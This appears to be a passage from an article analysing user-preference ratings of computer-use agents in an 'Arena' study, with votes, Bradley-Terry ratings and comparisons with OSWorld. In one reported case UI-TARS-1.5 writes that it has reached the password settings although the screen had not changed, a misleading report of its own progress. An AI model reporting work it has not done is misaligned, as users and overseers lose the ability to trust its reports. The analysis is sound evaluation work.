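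After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. It converted the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *m* a strength β_m and sets

probability that A beats B = exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + exp(β_B))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1167, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1140. The ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, so a 27-point gap means that users should prefer Sonnet 4 about 54% of the time. The paper reports that the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but with 416 and 507 votes, each rating should be uncertain by roughly 30 points in either direction, so the order is not settled. Users marked 52.0% of Sonnet 4's runs as correct and 52.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

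Some agents ranked quite differently on the benchmarks. UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenAI's Operator took the top two places on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, but both Claude models beat them in the Arena. CoAct-1, an agent that can also write and run code, completed 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified, where Sonnet 4 has not exceeded 43.9% in the official results. In the Arena, CoAct-1 came fifth, and users marked 41.8% of its runs as correct. (It had only 110 votes, so its true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 51%.)

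The choice of tasks probably explains more of this than users' tastes do. CoAct-1 trailed Sonnet 4 on correctness as well as preference, and agents that were correct more often also won more often. An AI model judged only 207 of 1,000 sampled Arena tasks to be similar to OSWorld's, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those 207 than on the rest. An agent can therefore do well on OSWorld and still struggle with tasks that users choose themselves.

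When both agents were correct, neither speed nor the number of steps affected the vote much. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. In some of the 100 cases that Wang and colleagues examined more closely, users preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made progress or tried to correct itself. A final-state score would not reflect these qualities, which matter to someone who plans to finish the job themselves.

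In one pair of runs, the user wanted to encrypt a contract with a password and then reopen it to verify the encryption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won, and the user marked its run correct. From the replay, users can see that UI-TARS-1.5 reached the password settings but then went through eight steps in a row with no change on the screen. During those steps it wrote that the password box was finally ready, and two steps later that it had already entered the password interface. It was repeating actions that had no effect, like the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times.

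### What users can't judge from a replay

Users watched replays of the screen, which didn't show the tool calls where many of CoAct-1's errors occurred. Three people who independently labelled 100 recordings agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's α (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, but people who watch the same replay can all miss an error it doesn't show.

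Confident or thoughtful wording may also sway users. They more often chose agents whose written reasoning contained more words such as "retry", "mistake" and "adjust". Those agents were also correct more often, so the wording may just accompany better work. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and counting such words is an even weaker test of self-correction than reading the agents' reflections.

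Even the best agents in the Arena were fully correct only about half the time, so a high rating doesn't mean that an agent is reliable. About a third of the votes were ties, and a "both bad" vote counts the same as any other tie in the ratings. An agent that ties with a strong opponent therefore gets the same credit whether both failed or both succeeded.

The votes also provide little evidence about long or risky work. Runs stopped after 50 steps, and when people voted again after seeing only the first 15, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.71. A limit of 300 steps might change the ranking again. The study removed tasks that needed online accounts, payments or changes to the system, where a mistake could do the most damage.

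Users' choices are more useful when there is no single correct result to check for. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses them in 50 desktop scenarios where an agent has already caused harm, such as losing data or costing the user money. People compare complete recordings of two attempts to repair the harm and choose the better one. One agent might restore most of the files quickly while another restores them all but takes much longer, and a checker can't determine which the user would prefer. A checker can count the restored files, though, which people may not be able to do from the recordings.
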